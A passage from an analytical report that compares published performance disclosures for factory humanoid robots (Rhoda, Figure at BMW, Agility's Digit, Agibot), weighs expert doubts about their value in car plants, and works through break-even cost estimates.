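
### The disclosures side by side

The robots' makers supplied most of the figures in the table. Of the rest, the averages for Figure 02 and for Digit at GXO come from the calculations above, the remark about speed comes from BMW, and New Market Pitch compiled the Schaeffler entry.

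| Robot | Named site | Task | Duration | Speed | Reliability | Variation tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhoda, decanting video | None | Unpack 10 kg boxes of bearings | 90 minutes | Viewers can time it | One uncut run, no success rate | Torn bags, broken straps, turned boxes |
| Rhoda, container video | None | Break down 23 kg containers | 160 minutes | Viewers can time it | One uncut run, no success rate | Debris, hidden corners |
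| Rhoda, manufacturing evaluation | None | "Component processing" | Not published | Under 2 minutes per cycle | No interventions, number of cycles unknown | Not published |
| Figure 02 | BMW, Spartanburg | Load sheet metal for welding | 11 months, 1,250+ hours | Target 84 seconds, average about 150 including any waiting | Targets only | Not published |
| Figure 03 | BMW, Spartanburg | Sort parts into a trolley | Began June 2026 | Slower than a person, according to BMW | Not published | Shifted, rotated and partly hidden parts |
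| Digit | GXO, Flowery Branch | Move and stack totes | About 17 months to 100,000 totes | About 270 totes per weekday for the whole site | Not published | Some change in lighting and tote position |
| Digit | Schaeffler, Cheraw | Carry 11 kg baskets to a washer | Daily shifts since early 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Agibot | Longcheer, Nanchang | Load, unload and move tablets | Six days, around the clock | Not published | 100% in telling good products from faulty ones | Not published |

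Rhoda is well behind on named sites and hours. Its two long videos total a little over four hours, and Figure 02 ran for about 300 times as long. But anyone can watch Rhoda's videos and count the mistakes, while the running times and totals for Figure 02 and Digit don't show how often those robots needed help.

No company in the table has published an intervention rate for a long deployment, so the evidence doesn't show how Rhoda's robot compares with the others on reliability, the measure that would matter most to many plants. Only Rhoda reports a result of this kind, operation "without human intervention," but the number of cycles is unknown.

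Rhoda compares best in the last column, because its robots handled torn and bent packaging while most of the others moved rigid objects that arrived in a fairly regular way. Figure 03's parts arrived less regularly, but they also keep their shape. If Figure or Agility publishes a success rate of 99.5% and Rhoda one of 97%, Rhoda's result could still be more impressive, because a torn bag is much more likely than a plastic bin to cause a fault that stops a robot. Buyers who handle plastic bins would still have no reason to accept the lower rate, but those who handle torn bags would learn little from the higher one.

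### Doubts about general-purpose robots in car plants

Some experts question whether humanoid robots are worth buying even if they work. Ben Armstrong, executive director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, said humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. Jack Ewing reported the remark in The New York Times. The Star reprinted his report as *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), and Carscoops summarized it in *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Carscoops adds that car factories are already heavily automated, which may limit how much more humanoids can contribute.

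Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the Spartanburg plant, conceded that the robots there are "still slower than humans" but said they were improving quickly. Carmakers also argue that robots could take over repetitive jobs that are hard to fill. In those jobs, the alternative to a slow robot may be an unfilled position. Figure would presumably answer Armstrong with its claim that a fixed machine or a conventional arm can't do the sorting job at all, because the robot has to pick out loose parts and then pull a heavy trolley.

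Robert of Hexagon told Koetsier that customers should think of a fleet that moves between jobs as demand shifts around the factory. Such a fleet would answer Armstrong well if it worked, because a simple machine that does one job stands idle when that job runs out. Hexagon has a plan with Schaeffler that could grow to 1,000 robots, but so far the deployments in the table mostly involve a single job or two closely related ones. Agility's former product chief, Melonee Wise, said in October 2025 that the AI in current humanoids was not robust enough for the market, according to New Market Pitch.

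General Motors has been testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, said hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". Rhoda also avoids legs, using fixed arms for its current work and wheels for its humanoid, so the doubts about walking robots hardly apply to it.

Dynamo's *Agility Robotics humanoid*, an investor's analysis, estimates that at $8,500 a month, Agility's Digit costs the same as warehouse labor if it works about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts. Two eight-hour shifts every weekday provide about 347 hours, so the robot would need 95% uptime to break even. If the estimate assumes that Digit works as fast as a person, a robot half as fast would need 660 of the roughly 730 hours in a month. Mayfield's revenue forecast for each Rhoda robot is almost the same as Agility's yearly fee, so a Rhoda robot would need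 to work similar hours to break even.

Rhoda's decanting job may also have a cheap solution. A factory that buys bearings from the same supplier every week could ask for them in reusable bins, which would eliminate the cardboard, straps and bags and the need for a robot to handle them. A warehouse that receives goods from hundreds of suppliers can't easily do that, so it is a better customer for Rhoda, but new items also arrive most often there.
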